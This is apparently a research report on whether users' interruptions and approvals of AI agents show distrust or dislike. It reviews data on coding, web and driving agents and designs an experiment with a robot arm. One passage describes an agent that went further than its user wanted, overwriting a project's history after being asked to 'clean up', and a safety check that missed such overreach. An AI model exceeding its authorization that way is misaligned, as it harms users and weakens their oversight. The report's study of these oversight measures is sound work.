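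Replaced refusals could explain much of the rise of 20 percentage points, though perhaps not all of it. Users refuse about 3% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). If refusals were independent of each other, a turn would need about seven requests to have a 20% chance of at least one refusal. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports an average of around ten actions per user message, but some of these, such as reading files, need no approval. Comparing new and experienced users within the same approval mode would help settle how much of the rise comes from replaced refusals.

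### Harder tasks and users who stay

Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, as Anthropic acknowledges, and people in its data interrupted more often on complex tasks. Longer turns also give people more chances to interrupt. Anthropic found that a typical message from a novice led to about 5 actions, compared with 12 for an expert. If people interrupt 5% of 5-action turns, and are equally likely to interrupt at every action, they will interrupt about 12% of 12-action turns. The rate per turn could therefore rise to 9% even if users became less likely to object to any single action.

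This calculation probably exaggerates the effect. Anthropic's ratings describe expertise in a particular task, which may differ from experience with Claude Code. After adjusting for the kind and value of the work, the user's occupation and other factors, the difference in actions also shrinks to 9% per level of expertise, or about 41% from the lowest of the five levels to the highest. With 41% more actions, the interruption rate would rise only from 5% to 7%.

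The rate could also rise without anyone changing, if the people who interrupt more are also the ones who keep using the product. Suppose five in six new users interrupt 4% of turns and the rest interrupt 10%, for an average of 5%. If most of the first group leaves, so that the proportions are reversed among experienced users, the average becomes 9%. The most experienced users were unusual, since reaching 750 sessions between signing up in late September and the study's publication in February would take about five sessions a day, including weekends. Following the same people over time would show how much of the rise comes from differences in who keeps using the product.

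Manual approval was the default for new users, so some of the increase in auto-approval may also just reflect people discovering a setting they would have liked from the beginning.

Between August and December 2025, average interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This seems to fit a trust-only model better. But people also have less to correct when the agent is better, so interventions could fall even if their trust did not change. These figures are also per session, whereas the rise from 5% to 9% is per turn.

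*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides an outside check, using sessions that open-source developers chose to share. Claude Code users interrupted between 3.5% and 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote, and the rate stayed stable over the months of the study. This does not contradict Anthropic's finding, because the rate across all users can stay stable even if individual users' rates change as they gain experience.

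Interruptions were also only a small part of the developers' objections. After about 46% of their messages, they waited for the agent to finish and then corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure. Developers pushed back about as often in sessions where the agent wrote almost all the code as in other sessions, so letting an agent do more does not seem to mean accepting its work more readily.

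### When approval becomes a habit

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code, up from 93% in its earlier account of auto mode. Anthropic was describing its own product, and it used the figure to argue for replacing most of these requests with an automated check. It suspects many people click through without reading, though the high approval rate could also mean nearly all the commands were acceptable.

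In one test, 1,053 professional testers recruited through a research company worked with a software agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

Testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, so real users may catch more dangerous commands. The independent developer Simon Willison still agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not keep them safe. He also points out that the automated check would have missed 11% of the dangerous commands.

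If people approve without reading, an approval is weak evidence that they wanted the action. Suppose a user reads a random 13.6% of requests, refuses the ones they object to and approves everything else. An approval then raises the odds that they are happy with the action by only 16%, because they would also approve 86.4% of the actions they object to. A refusal is much more informative. If this user refuses 3% of all requests, they must object to about 22% of the ones they read. An analyst who treated every approval as consent would conclude that they object to only 3%. People probably look more closely at alarming commands, so the true figure may lie between 3% and 22%.

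The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, 13 times the rate for individual commands. A plan is closer than a command to a statement of what the agent intends to achieve, and Anthropic found that people make about 70% of the decisions on what to do but only 20% of the decisions on how to do it. The high rejection rate may therefore reflect dislike more than distrust. But people can also reject a plan because they think it will not work, and they may read plans more carefully because there are fewer of them.

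Inattention also affects what standing permission indicates about a user's trust. Suppose 1 command in 100 is harmful and does 100 units of harm, while reading a request takes time and effort equivalent to 0.5 units. A user who always catches the harmful command by reading prevents an average of 1 unit of harm per request, so reading is worthwhile. A user who catches only 13.6% of harmful commands prevents 0.136 units per request and does better to grant standing permission. Both users trust the agent equally, but the second grants permission because they have little confidence in their own checking.

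Standing permission is widespread. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written rules allowing some commands to run without a request, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. On 14 August, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several plans. In this mode, the automated check, rather than the user, reviews actions. A later session without requests may therefore reflect the default, so an analyst should not treat it as the sign of trust that an active choice might be.

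Even an attentive user's approval may cover less than it seems to. Anthropic tested an earlier version of the check on 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the check missed 17%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check detected the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For instance, one user asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the check treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history. Sometimes it relied on the user's approval of a similar action earlier in the session.

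### Silence after the work is done

Researchers who build models of users from recorded sessions also have to decide how to interpret a user's silence. In *SWE-WhatIf*, Kim, Wu and Kim (2026) created simulated users from 89 coding sessions to replay the sessions with different agents. Their system uses each user's messages, and the outcomes the user "implicitly accepted", to infer what the user wanted. If a user never checked an outcome, the system may infer that they wanted something they had merely overlooked.

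Kim and colleagues tested the simulation by telling one agent to repeat the actions that the real user had objected to and another to avoid them. Scores rose with the share of the user's goals that the agent met and fell with the number of messages the simulated user had to send. The agent that avoided the actions won 66.3% of comparisons, counting ties as half a win. This suggests that objections in a log can help predict which behaviour will need correcting. But the simulated user's objections came from the same log, and the test cannot show whether the real user disliked those actions or doubted that they would work.

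Users can also reject work without mentioning it. Baumann and colleagues found that people deleted about 30% of agent-written code before saving their work to the project. Some may have complained in the conversation first, but others probably just removed what they did not want. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore restrict their study of 20,574 coding sessions, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, to problems that developers raised in writing. They leave out preferences because they think chat logs cannot support reliable conclusions about them.

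People may also leave an agent uninterrupted because they supervise it at another time. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), which draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, distinguishes monitoring an agent while it works from auditing its work afterwards and from setting its permissions and constraints beforehand. A scientist who has restricted the agent to a copy of the data may have little reason to interrupt it, even if b is low, because a failure would do little harm. In the decision rule, the restriction raises r_F.

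### How people intervened with a web agent

Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded complete takeovers, including what happened afterwards. Twenty people each used a browser agent for ten set tasks, such as finding a flight within a budget, and ten of their own, producing 400 recordings. The agent highlighted each action before taking it, and participants could let it continue, pause it or take over at any time. Participants could attempt a task up to three times and chose which attempt to submit, so the recordings may leave out some of the worst failures.

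Guo and colleagues use four measures to describe each person's interventions. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the user performs steps 5, 6 and 10.

| Measure | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | Interventions divided by all steps | 2/10 = 0.2 |
| Intensity | Human steps divided by agent steps | 3/7 = 0.43 |
| Position | Average position of the human steps, where 1 is the end of the task | (0.5 + 0.6 + 1)/3 = 0.7 |
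| Handback rate | Share of interventions after which the agent acts again | 1/2 = 0.5 |

A statistical procedure then sorted participants into four groups. The "hands-off" group almost never intervened, while the "hands-on" group intervened often and alternated with the agent. "Collaborative" users intervened briefly and relatively early, and consistently returned control. "Takeover" users intervened rarely and late, and tended to finish the task themselves. The differences seem real, but with 20 people in four groups, they describe these participants better than they describe users in general. The step counts are also hard to reconcile, because the paper gives a total of 1,476 human steps but its averages per task imply only about 500.

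Participants gave several reasons for intervening. Some corrected errors, such as when the agent clicked the wrong element or kept repeating itself. Some stepped in because the agent had departed from their preferences. Others helped it with things it handled badly, such as drop-down menus and the puzzles websites use to keep out bots. A few stopped it to prevent mistakes, especially ones they could not undo. Guo and colleagues do not report how common each reason was.

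### Predicting the next intervention

Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict at each step whether the user would intervene. They tested the models on 251 steps, 37 of which were interventions.

| Method | Steps predicted correctly | Interventions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict no intervention | 85.3% | 0 of 37 | 0 |
| Best trained model | 85.3% | 8 of 37 | 8 |
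| Gemini 2.5 Pro, with two examples and reasoning | 64.1% | 21 of 37 | 74 |

The trained model was therefore no more accurate overall than a rule that never predicts an intervention, although it correctly predicted some interventions. The paper's headline improvement of 61.4% to 63.4% is measured against the same models before training, which performed far worse than this rule.

The researchers then built an agent that asked for input only when a model predicted that the user would intervene. Sixteen people rated it 36.8% higher on average than the original participants had rated the earlier agent. Twelve of the 16 had never used the earlier agent, so differences between the groups may account for some of the gap. Such a model could learn that people often step in at payment pages without showing whether they doubt the agent or want to choose the card themselves.

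### What reasons and handbacks can separate

After taking over, a user applies the same rule to the remaining steps to decide whether to hand control back. In all the invented examples below, r_T is 0 and r_F is −6, and each user makes this decision after taking over for one step.

| User | This step | Remaining steps | Hands control back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants a different brand | b = 1, r_S = −1 | b = 0.9, r_S = 4 | Yes |
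| Doubts that the agent can use a menu | b = 0.1, r_S = 4 | b = 0.9, r_S = 4 | Yes |
| Doubts the agent in general | b = 0.1, r_S = 4 | b = 0.3, r_S = 4 | No |
| Would rather shop in person or by hand | b = 1, r_S = −1 | b = 1, r_S = −1 | No |

A quick handback is thus evidence against general distrust. It does not show whether the user disliked the step or doubted that the agent could do it, since the first two users behave identically. Their stated reasons could separate them, for example if one says "I wanted the other brand" and the other says "it can't open the menu". If people explain themselves accurately, an analyst who sees both the reason and the handback can tell all four cases apart.

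Some reasons remain ambiguous even then. When the agent ignores an instruction to find shoes under $100, Guo and colleagues count this as a conflict with preferences. The user dislikes the expensive shoes, but has also learned that the agent overlooks instructions, which could lower b for every later step. By contrast, a participant who asked for toothpaste and mentioned a brand only after seeing the agent's choice had little reason to trust the agent less.

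Anthropic reports less specific reasons for interruptions. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users most often interrupted to provide missing technical context or corrections (32%), which could reflect either distrust or dislike. In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. But in 7% the user had already received enough help, in another 7% they wanted to take the next step themselves, and in 5% they were changing the requirements. So at least 19% of interruptions need not have involved any doubt about the agent or any fault in what it was doing. Claude inferred all of these reasons from the sessions, so they are less direct evidence than users' own answers would be.

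Human judges also find it hard to infer reasons from conversations. In Tang and colleagues' study, two researchers independently labelled the causes of the same 100 problems, and their labels were identical for 65% of them. Guo and colleagues had the advantage of asking participants for their reasons, but people who explain an intervention after finishing a task may partly reconstruct those reasons from how it turned out.

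The handback rate also has weaknesses. It counts an intervention at the final click as a failure to hand back control, even though the agent has no steps left. Late interventions therefore tend to lower the rate whatever the user thinks of the agent, which may partly explain the "takeover" group. A tired user may also return control to an agent they still distrust and watch it more closely. Comparing only interventions with several steps left would correct the error from late interventions, and recording how soon users step in again would help detect when they handed back control despite distrust.

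## An experiment that separates the two

We can combine several of the tests described so far into one experiment that separates distrust from dislike. It uses the stated success rates from the delegation studies, the varied stakes from the table-clearing study and the opposite actions from the search mission. We designed the experiment for this report, and its results for operators A and B are calculated, not measured. The general approach is common in economics. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, argues that experiments can separate beliefs from preferences and vary what people know and what they stand to gain.

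An operator watches a robot arm clear wine glasses and can take over whenever it reaches for one. Before each attempt, a computer picks one of three conditions at random:

- **Guaranteed:** the experimenter guarantees that the arm will succeed.
- **Told:** the experimenter states a success rate of 0.7.
- **Untold:** the experimenter says nothing about the arm's chances.

The glass, the arm's movement and the effort of taking over are the same in all three conditions, so the values and the choice noise should be the same too. Only the operator's probability of success should differ. It should be 1 in the guaranteed condition, 0.7 in the told condition and b in the untold condition.

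### What each condition gives

Under the choice model, the log-odds of a takeover are

- L_G = k·(r_T − r_S) in the guaranteed condition
- L_0.7 = k·(r_T − r_S) + 0.3·k·(r_S − r_F) in the told condition
- L_U = k·(r_T − r_S) + (1−b)·k·(r_S − r_F) in the untold condition

In the guaranteed condition, success is certain, so r_F drops out. An operator who still takes over more than half the time has positive log-odds of taking over. Since k is positive, r_S must be below r_T, which is the definition of dislike.

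The difference between the guaranteed and told conditions gives the stakes, multiplied by k:

k·(r_S − r_F) = (L_0.7 − L_G) / 0.3

This measures how strongly the operator's takeovers respond to the chance of failure. The untold condition then gives trust:

b = 1 − 0.3·(L_U − L_G) / (L_0.7 − L_G)

Both differences in this formula are proportional to k, so k cancels and the analyst does not need to know it. The guaranteed and told conditions fix a straight line on a graph of log-odds against the stated rate, and b is the rate at which this line reaches the untold log-odds. This is the stated rate that would make the operator take over as often as they do when told nothing. The method fails only if the operator does not care whether the arm succeeds, because the line is then flat and every b fits.

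### Operators A and B again

Operator A has a b of 0.5 and values success at 2. Operator B has a b of 0.8 and values success at −0.25. Both value failure at −4 and taking over at 0, and k is 1. The table gives their takeover rates, with the log-odds in brackets.

| Condition | Operator A | Operator B |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed | 12% (−2) | 56% (0.25) |
| Told 0.7 | 45% (−0.2) | 80% (1.375) |
| Untold | 73% (1) | 73% (1) |

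A 0.3 chance of failure raises A's log-odds by 1.8, so certain failure would raise them by 6. A's log-odds are 3 higher in the untold condition than in the guaranteed one, so A acts as if the chance of failure were 3/6, which gives a b of 0.5. For B, a 0.3 chance of failure raises the log-odds by 1.125, so certain failure would raise them by 3.75. B's log-odds are 0.75 higher in the untold condition, so B acts as if the chance of failure were 0.75/3.75, or 0.2, which gives a b of 0.8.

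B takes over more often when told 70% than when told nothing, because B had expected 80%. An announcement meant to reassure operators would make B more nervous.

### How many attempts it would take

If each operator made about 17 attempts in the guaranteed condition, researchers would have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference between A and B. Showing that A takes over less than half the time would need about 11 attempts, but showing that B takes over more than half the time would need about 500, because B's dislike is mild compared with the noise in the choices.

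Telling the two values of b apart would take about 100 attempts per condition from each operator, again with an 80% chance of success. Estimating either b to within 0.05 would take about 900 attempts per condition. These figures are rough, especially the smaller ones, because the formula divides one noisy difference by another.

At 20 seconds each, 300 attempts would take an operator 100 minutes. Researchers could shorten the sessions by pooling data from several operators, but simple averages would be misleading. If half the operators were like A and half like B, the average takeover rates would be 34%, 62% and 73%. The formula would give a b of 0.57, although the true average is 0.65, and nobody could tell from the 34% that half the operators disliked the action. A statistical model that estimates separate values for each person, while assuming that people are somewhat alike, would handle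 this better.

### Adding an opposite action

The guaranteed condition shows whether an operator dislikes what the arm is doing, but not why. Some object to the action, and others want to do the job themselves, like the drivers who took over for a joyride.

An experiment could separate these reasons by having the arm clear the glass on some guaranteed attempts and deliberately leave it on the table on others. An operator who takes over can do either, so r_T is the same in both cases. The difference in log-odds therefore depends only on which of the two outcomes the operator prefers. The table shows two invented operators with k = 1.

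| | Arm clears the glass | Arm leaves the glass | Taking over | Takes over from clearing | Takes over from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to clear it personally | 2 | 0 | 3 | 73% | 95% |
| Wants the glass left alone | 0 | 2 | 1 | 73% | 27% |

The two operators take over equally often when the arm clears the glass. The first wants the glass cleared but enjoys clearing it themselves, so the arm should offer control and otherwise carry on as before. The second wants the arm to do something different.

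### Varying the stakes

The three conditions give each value only multiplied by k. Paying operators a known amount per takeover, as suggested earlier, would put the values in euros. Suppose operator A's values are already in euros, and the experimenter pays €1 per takeover. A's takeover rate in the guaranteed condition rises from 12% to 27%, an increase of 1 in the log-odds. The analyst can conclude that k is 1 per euro, that A values success €2 more than taking over, and that the stakes are €6.

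A fine for breakages would have a different effect. A €4 fine raises A's takeover rate in the told condition from 45% to 73%, but the rate in the guaranteed condition should stay at 12%, because nothing can break. If that rate rises too, A does not fully believe the guarantee.

Replacing the wine glass with a plastic cup would also change the stakes. Since b may differ between objects, the experimenter should run all three conditions with each object.

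### Asking for the operator's own probability

The experimenter could also ask operators directly how likely the arm is to succeed. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) argues for asking such questions in economics. One of his examples is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Many proposers offer half, and economists had taken this as evidence that people value fairness. But a proposer who cares only about money would also offer half if they thought the chance of acceptance equaled the share they offered. Out of $10, an offer of $5 would then earn them $2.50 on average, and an offer of $4 would earn $2.40. Manski considers six combinations of values and beliefs, and four of them lead to an even split.

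He argues that researchers should measure people's beliefs rather than assume they are accurate. People can be as wrong about a robot as American workers were about burglary in one survey he describes. On average, they estimated a 16% to 17% chance of being burgled in the next year, but a year later only 3% to 5% of a similar sample reported a burglary.

The experimenter should ask how likely the arm is to move this glass safely if it carries on, rather than how often it succeeds when the operator leaves it alone. Operators tend to leave it alone when its chances look good, so the answer to the second question would usually be higher. Manski and a colleague took similar care when they asked students what they would earn with and without a degree. They did not say why a student might have taken either path, so that students would not read anything into the choice. Manski also suggests accepting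 a range such as "30 to 70 percent", because some people answer 50% when they mean they have no idea.

Even a perfect answer would not show whether the operator dislikes the action. An operator with the same b as A, 0.5, who valued success at −0.5 and failure at −1.5 would also take over 73% of the time, but out of dislike. The operator's own estimate is a useful check on the b from the untold condition, but it cannot replace the guaranteed condition.

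### Rewarding accurate answers

Operators may answer carelessly if nothing depends on their answers. Decision researchers often address this with matching probabilities. In *Ambiguity Attitudes in a Large Representative Sample*, Dimmock, Kouwenberg and Wakker (2016) define a matching probability as the known chance of winning a prize at which a person is indifferent between taking that chance and betting on an uncertain event for the same prize.

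For the table-clearing arm, the operator might choose between winning €15 if the arm moves the next glass safely and winning €15 if a ball drawn from a box is purple. The box holds 100 balls, 50 of them purple at first. The experimenter lowers the number of purple balls if the operator prefers the box and raises it if they prefer the arm, until the operator finds the two bets equally good. Dimmock and colleagues stopped after at most six choices. As in the control-premium experiment, attitudes to risk do not matter, because both bets pay the same prize.

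The untold condition similarly finds the known success rate that has the same effect as the unknown one, using takeovers instead of bets. But many people prefer known odds to unknown odds, even when they have no reason to think the known odds are better. An operator who thinks the arm has a 50% chance of success might treat this like a known chance of 40%, and both methods would then give a b of 0.4. Dimmock and colleagues also found that people tend to treat unknown chances as closer to 50–50 than they believe them to be.

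*Belief hedges* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2021) shows how to measure attitudes to unknown odds without knowing the beliefs themselves, by using events whose probabilities offset each other. In a simple version, the operator would bet that the arm will succeed in some questions and that it will fail in others. The probabilities of success and failure must add up to 1. If the matching probabilities are 0.6 for success and 0.2 for failure, they fall short by 0.2, which suggests a dislike of unknown odds. Dividing the shortfall equally between the two gives a b of 0.7. This correction is incomplete, because a tendency towards 50–50 would not change the total.

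Paying operators for accuracy can also fail if they have a stake in the outcome, as *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (2022) explains. The owner of an heirloom glass might bet that the arm will fail, as a kind of insurance. It would be safer to ask about an identical glass that belongs to the laboratory.

Questions about self-confidence need a further precaution, because people who like control overstate their own chances. *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* reduces this problem by having people choose between two bets on themselves, each on a different task, so that both give them equal control. With this method, participants put their chance of finishing in the top half at 54% on average, slightly above the accurate group average of 50%.

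Finally, a bet on the arm could change whether the operator takes over, since they might let the arm continue to win the bet. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Nondistortionary belief elicitation*, work out when researchers can reward accurate beliefs about a choice without distorting the choice. In this experiment, the simplest solution is to ask for bets only on separate attempts that the operator cannot interrupt.

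### If operators do not believe the stated rate

An operator who ignored every announcement would take over 73% of the time in all three conditions. An analyst who looked only at the guaranteed condition would wrongly conclude that the operator disliked the action. The analyst should suspect a problem if the takeover rate is the same in the guaranteed and told conditions.

Partial disbelief is harder to notice. Suppose A moves only halfway from their own estimate towards each announced rate, so that a guarantee raises b to 0.75 and a stated rate of 0.7 raises it to 0.6. A then takes over 38% of the time with the guarantee, 60% with the stated rate and 73% with neither. The formula still gives the correct b of 0.5, because A discounts both announcements to the same extent. But the guaranteed condition makes dislike look more likely than it is. If A valued success at 0.5 instead of 2, A would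 take over 65% of the time despite the guarantee and would seem to dislike an action they mildly wanted. If A believed the guarantee completely but moved only halfway towards the 0.7, the estimate of b would also be wrong, at about 0.63.

People sometimes discount what researchers tell them about a system. In *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces* (2022), participants agreed more often with an AI model that was right 90% of the time than with one that was right 60%, even when the researchers told them that the better model's accuracy was only 60%. Doubting a stated rate can be reasonable even when the rate is true. An operator may accept that the arm moved 70% of glasses safely in tests but expect it to do worse on a crowded table. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (2019) studies a similar gap between a model's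 stated performance on test data and the performance people expect in use.

The best remedy is probably to base the stated rate on something operators can see. In the told condition, a computer could decide whether the gripper holds or slips by drawing a ball from a box with 70 winning balls out of 100. In the guaranteed condition, all 100 would win. The stated rates would then be true, and operators would not have to take the experimenter's word for how skilful the arm is.

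The experimenter should still ask operators what they think the rate is. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, measured people's belief in a model's accuracy separately from their willingness to follow it. The model's confidence in its predictions affected belief in its accuracy, but whether people followed the model generally depended more on its stated and observed accuracy. We therefore can't assume that an announcement changed beliefs just because it changed behaviour.

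If operators do not believe any guarantee, the experimenter could state two lower rates instead. Operator A's log-odds would be −0.2 at a rate of 0.7 and 1.6 at a rate of 0.4. Extending a line through these points to a rate of 1 gives −2, the same as in the guaranteed condition. This assumes the line stays straight beyond the observed rates, and any error in the two points has a larger effect the further the line is extended.

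### If trust changes during the session

The untold condition should measure a single b, but b may change as the operator watches the arm. Suppose A begins with a b of 0.5, held as firmly as if they had seen five successes and five failures. Ten successes in a row should raise b to 0.75 by Bayes' rule. If A updates only half as fast, like the participants in the study by Biswas and colleagues, b would rise to about 0.63. A's takeover rate would then fall from 73% to 56%, and an average over the whole session would be wrong for both the start and the end.

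The experimenter can limit this by hiding the outcomes until the session is over, for example by having the arm carry each glass behind a screen. Picking the condition at random for each attempt also ensures that tiredness and practice affect all three conditions about equally. The analyst can then estimate b separately for early and late attempts to check whether it changed.

The announcements might change b. After hearing "70%" many times, an operator could assume 70% when told nothing. Drawing balls from a box should help, because the draws provide no information about the arm's ability. But Manski describes experiments in which people's estimates moved towards an unrelated number that had been mentioned. This effect, called anchoring, seems strongest when people know little about the subject. To detect it, the experimenter could tell half the operators 70% and the other half 40%. If the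 two halves take over at different rates in the untold condition, the announcements have probably affected b.

### The missing outcome after a takeover

A takeover usually prevents anyone from learning whether it was necessary. The analyst therefore cannot easily tell whether the operator's b was too low, and if it was, it can stay that way.

The same thing happens between people. In *Why So Cynical?*, participants watched short videos of strangers and decided whether to trust each one in an economic game. They greatly underestimated how trustworthy the strangers were. People find out when they were wrong to trust someone, but not when they were wrong to refuse. Participants who received feedback after every decision were less cynical than those who received it only after trusting someone.

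Car companies use simulation to fill in the missing outcome. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) describes how Waymo, which operates self-driving cars, did this for 6.1 million miles of driving with trained operators at the wheel. After each takeover, Waymo gave the car's software the car's position and speed and the recorded sensor data, and simulated what the car would have done. It then checked whether the simulated car would have overlapped with the recorded path of another road user. If so, it simulated how the other person would have reacted. For example, a driver behind the car might have braked if the car had slowed down for a pedestrian, but the recording shows no braking because the operator took over and kept up the speed.

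In more than 99.9% of takeovers, the simulation showed no contact. Only a tiny fraction of takeovers were for safety reasons, and a car can avoid contact while still doing something its operator did not want, so this result does not mean that nearly all the operators were too nervous. Schwall and colleagues call such simulations "informative, but not definitive".

Simulation is also more reliable over short periods. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) tries to predict what a car's camera would have recorded if the car had acted differently and other road users had behaved the same way. This approach suits roughly the first second after the change, because other drivers need about that long to react. A takeover that prevents a slowly developing problem would require a longer, less certain simulation.

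A laboratory experiment can avoid simulation by letting the arm continue on a random fifth of attempts, whatever the operator decides. The operator knows this may happen but not when. If letting the arm continue is worth V, choosing to take over is worth 0.8·r_T + 0.2·V, so its advantage is 0.8·(r_T − V) instead of r_T − V. The better choice stays the same. The log-odds shrink by a fifth in every condition, as if k were lower, and the estimate of b does not change.

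These attempts would show how often the arm succeeds when the operator wants to take over, which the analyst could compare with b. As before, the operator should see the results only after the session, unless the experiment is about how trust changes. The method suits laboratory glasses and driving simulators but not a car in traffic, where ignoring a takeover could injure someone.

### What each design identifies

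The table assumes that operators believe the announcements, follow the choice model and care whether the arm succeeds. "Action or control" means whether the operator objects to the action itself or wants to do the job personally.

| Design | Dislike (r_S below r_T) | k·(r_S − r_F) | Trust (b) | Choice noise (k) | Action or control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover log alone | No | No | No | No | No |
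| Takeover log and operator's own estimate of b | No | No | If the estimate is accurate | No | No |
| Guaranteed | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Guaranteed, with opposite actions | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Guaranteed and told | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Two stated rates below 1 | By extending the line | Yes | No | No | No |
| Guaranteed, told and untold | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| All three conditions, with a known payment for takeovers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
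| All three conditions, with a known payment and opposite actions | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

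## What remains undetermined after the best experiment

Even the full design, with its three conditions, a known payment and opposite actions, cannot always distinguish operators who differ in what they believe or want, because they can take over equally often in every condition.

### The scale of values

Without the payment, the experiment recovers only ratios of values. For example, Operator A's values for success (2) and failure (−4) could both be ten times as large if k were a tenth as high. The experiment can't distinguish someone who cares a lot and chooses erratically from someone who cares less and chooses consistently.

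For a single operator, this doesn't change what the arm should do. Either way, A is better off leaving the arm alone once its chance of success reaches 0.67. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a similarly harmless ambiguity in *When Your AI Deceives You*. When people compare an agent's attempts, their choices determine the value of each attempt only up to an added constant, but adding the same constant to every value doesn't change which behaviour is best.

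The scale matters when the arm serves two people who disagree. If one housemate wants the glass cleared and the other wants it left, we may want to know who cares more. Paying for takeovers would express both their values in euros, but a euro may matter less to the richer one. To compare how much they care, we have to assume that a euro is worth the same to both.

### What makes taking over attractive

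As with the plant operators, r_T = s·r_S + (1−s)·r_F + m, where s is self-confidence and m is everything else that makes manual control attractive or unattractive. With A's values for success and failure, r_T is 0 for all three operators below.

| Operator | s | m | r_T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoys control | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Neither enjoys nor minds it | 0.67 | 0 | 0 |
| Is confident but finds it tiring | 0.9 | −1.4 | 0 |

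An m of 1 is itself ambiguous. It could reflect enjoyment worth 1, or enjoyment worth 3 and effort that costs 2.

The experimenter could fix s in the same way as b, by drawing a ball to decide whether the operator's own attempt succeeds. If every operator had a 0.9 chance of success, taking over would be worth 2.4 to the first operator in the table, 1.4 to the second and 0 to the third. As before, this assumes that success is worth the same whoever achieves it. To separate effort from enjoyment, the experimenter would also have to change the task, for example by replacing the carrying with a button, and assume that pressing the button is as enjoyable as carrying.

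The difference matters if the operator's self-confidence is mistaken. Suppose the third operator actually succeeds only half the time. Taking over is then worth −2.4 to them on average, while letting the arm continue is worth −1 if it has the same chance of success. Showing this operator how often their own attempts fail might help more than improving the arm.

### When the cause of a failure matters

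Some people may mind a glass broken through clumsiness more than one broken by bad luck, though this report has so far assumed that both have the same value. In the told condition, a ball drawn from a box decides whether the gripper slips, while in the untold condition the arm may drop the glass because it is clumsy.

If operator A valued an unlucky breakage at −4 but a clumsy one at −6, A would take over 88% of the time in the untold condition. The experiment would then give a b of 0.33, although A's b is 0.5. An operator who had a b of 0.33 and didn't care about the cause of a breakage would produce the same results.

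Economists use the term "state-dependent utility" when the value of something depends on the circumstances in which a person receives it. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2025) gives the example of a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover within a year. We can't learn how likely she thinks his recovery is from the bets she accepts alone, because extra money is worth more to her if he recovers.

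In Tsakas's 2023 preprint, the wife is indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if her husband remains paralysed. If money is worth the same to her in both cases, she must put his chance of recovery at 90%. If money is worth twice as much to her when he recovers, her indifference implies 82%.

Watching her make more bets of this kind would not help, because for any other set of probabilities, we could rescale the value of money in each case and predict exactly the same choices. Drèze explains that probabilities and the scales of value enter the calculation only as products, much like trust and stakes in the basic proof. Leonard Savage, who helped found the theory, admitted that the problem was serious but said he was "willing to live with it".

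Drèze considers two ways to separate a person's beliefs from their values. The person can act to change the probabilities, or receive new information that changes them. In his example, a sailor plans to cross from Bermuda to the Azores as a storm approaches. Taking on a volunteer crew would make the boat less likely to lose its mast in a storm, and tomorrow's forecast will change the chance of meeting the storm. Neither is enough by itself, but together they can separate the sailor's beliefs from his values.

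The method assumes that having a crew doesn't change how much the sailor minds each outcome, and that the probabilities of the forecasts are given. According to Drèze, Karni's more general models relax both assumptions. Karni and colleagues had earlier proposed asking people what they would choose if told the probabilities. Tsakas considers such methods cumbersome because the choices are hypothetical. The told condition makes the choices real, but it still has to change the chance of failure without changing how bad a failure is.

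### Betting on something else

Tsakas's solution adds a second uncertain event, called a proxy. The proxy must be related to the outcome, but the person must have no stake in it once they know the outcome. In his example, the husband has a 50% chance of receiving an experimental drug and otherwise gets a placebo. If he recovers, his wife doesn't care which one he received.

A coin toss could decide whether the table-clearing arm gets new grip pads, with the result hidden from the operator. The operator would then bet on which pads the arm has, with some bets counting only if the glass survives and others only if it breaks. Because each bet applies to only one outcome for the glass, how much the operator minds a breakage should not affect which pads they bet on.

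Suppose the operator's bets imply a 60% chance of new pads if the glass survives and 30% if it breaks. Their overall probability that the glass survives must then be two thirds, because 0.6 × 2/3 + 0.3 × 1/3 = 0.5, the known chance of new pads. By Bayes' rule, b = 0.53 for the arm with its old pads.

The analyst would similarly infer from Operator A's bets that b is 0.5. The analyst could then work out that the stakes are 8 in the untold condition and 6 in the told one, so A minds a clumsy breakage more than an unlucky one. The method fails if the new pads don't change the operator's estimate. It also fails if the operator would be angrier about a breakage with old pads, because they would then care about the proxy itself.

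In *Do Bets Reveal Beliefs?*, Baccelli (2017) argues that any complete solution needs preferences that extend beyond choices. Tsakas uses only choices but acknowledges that his method replaces one outside assumption with another that is easier to defend.

### Betrayal aversion

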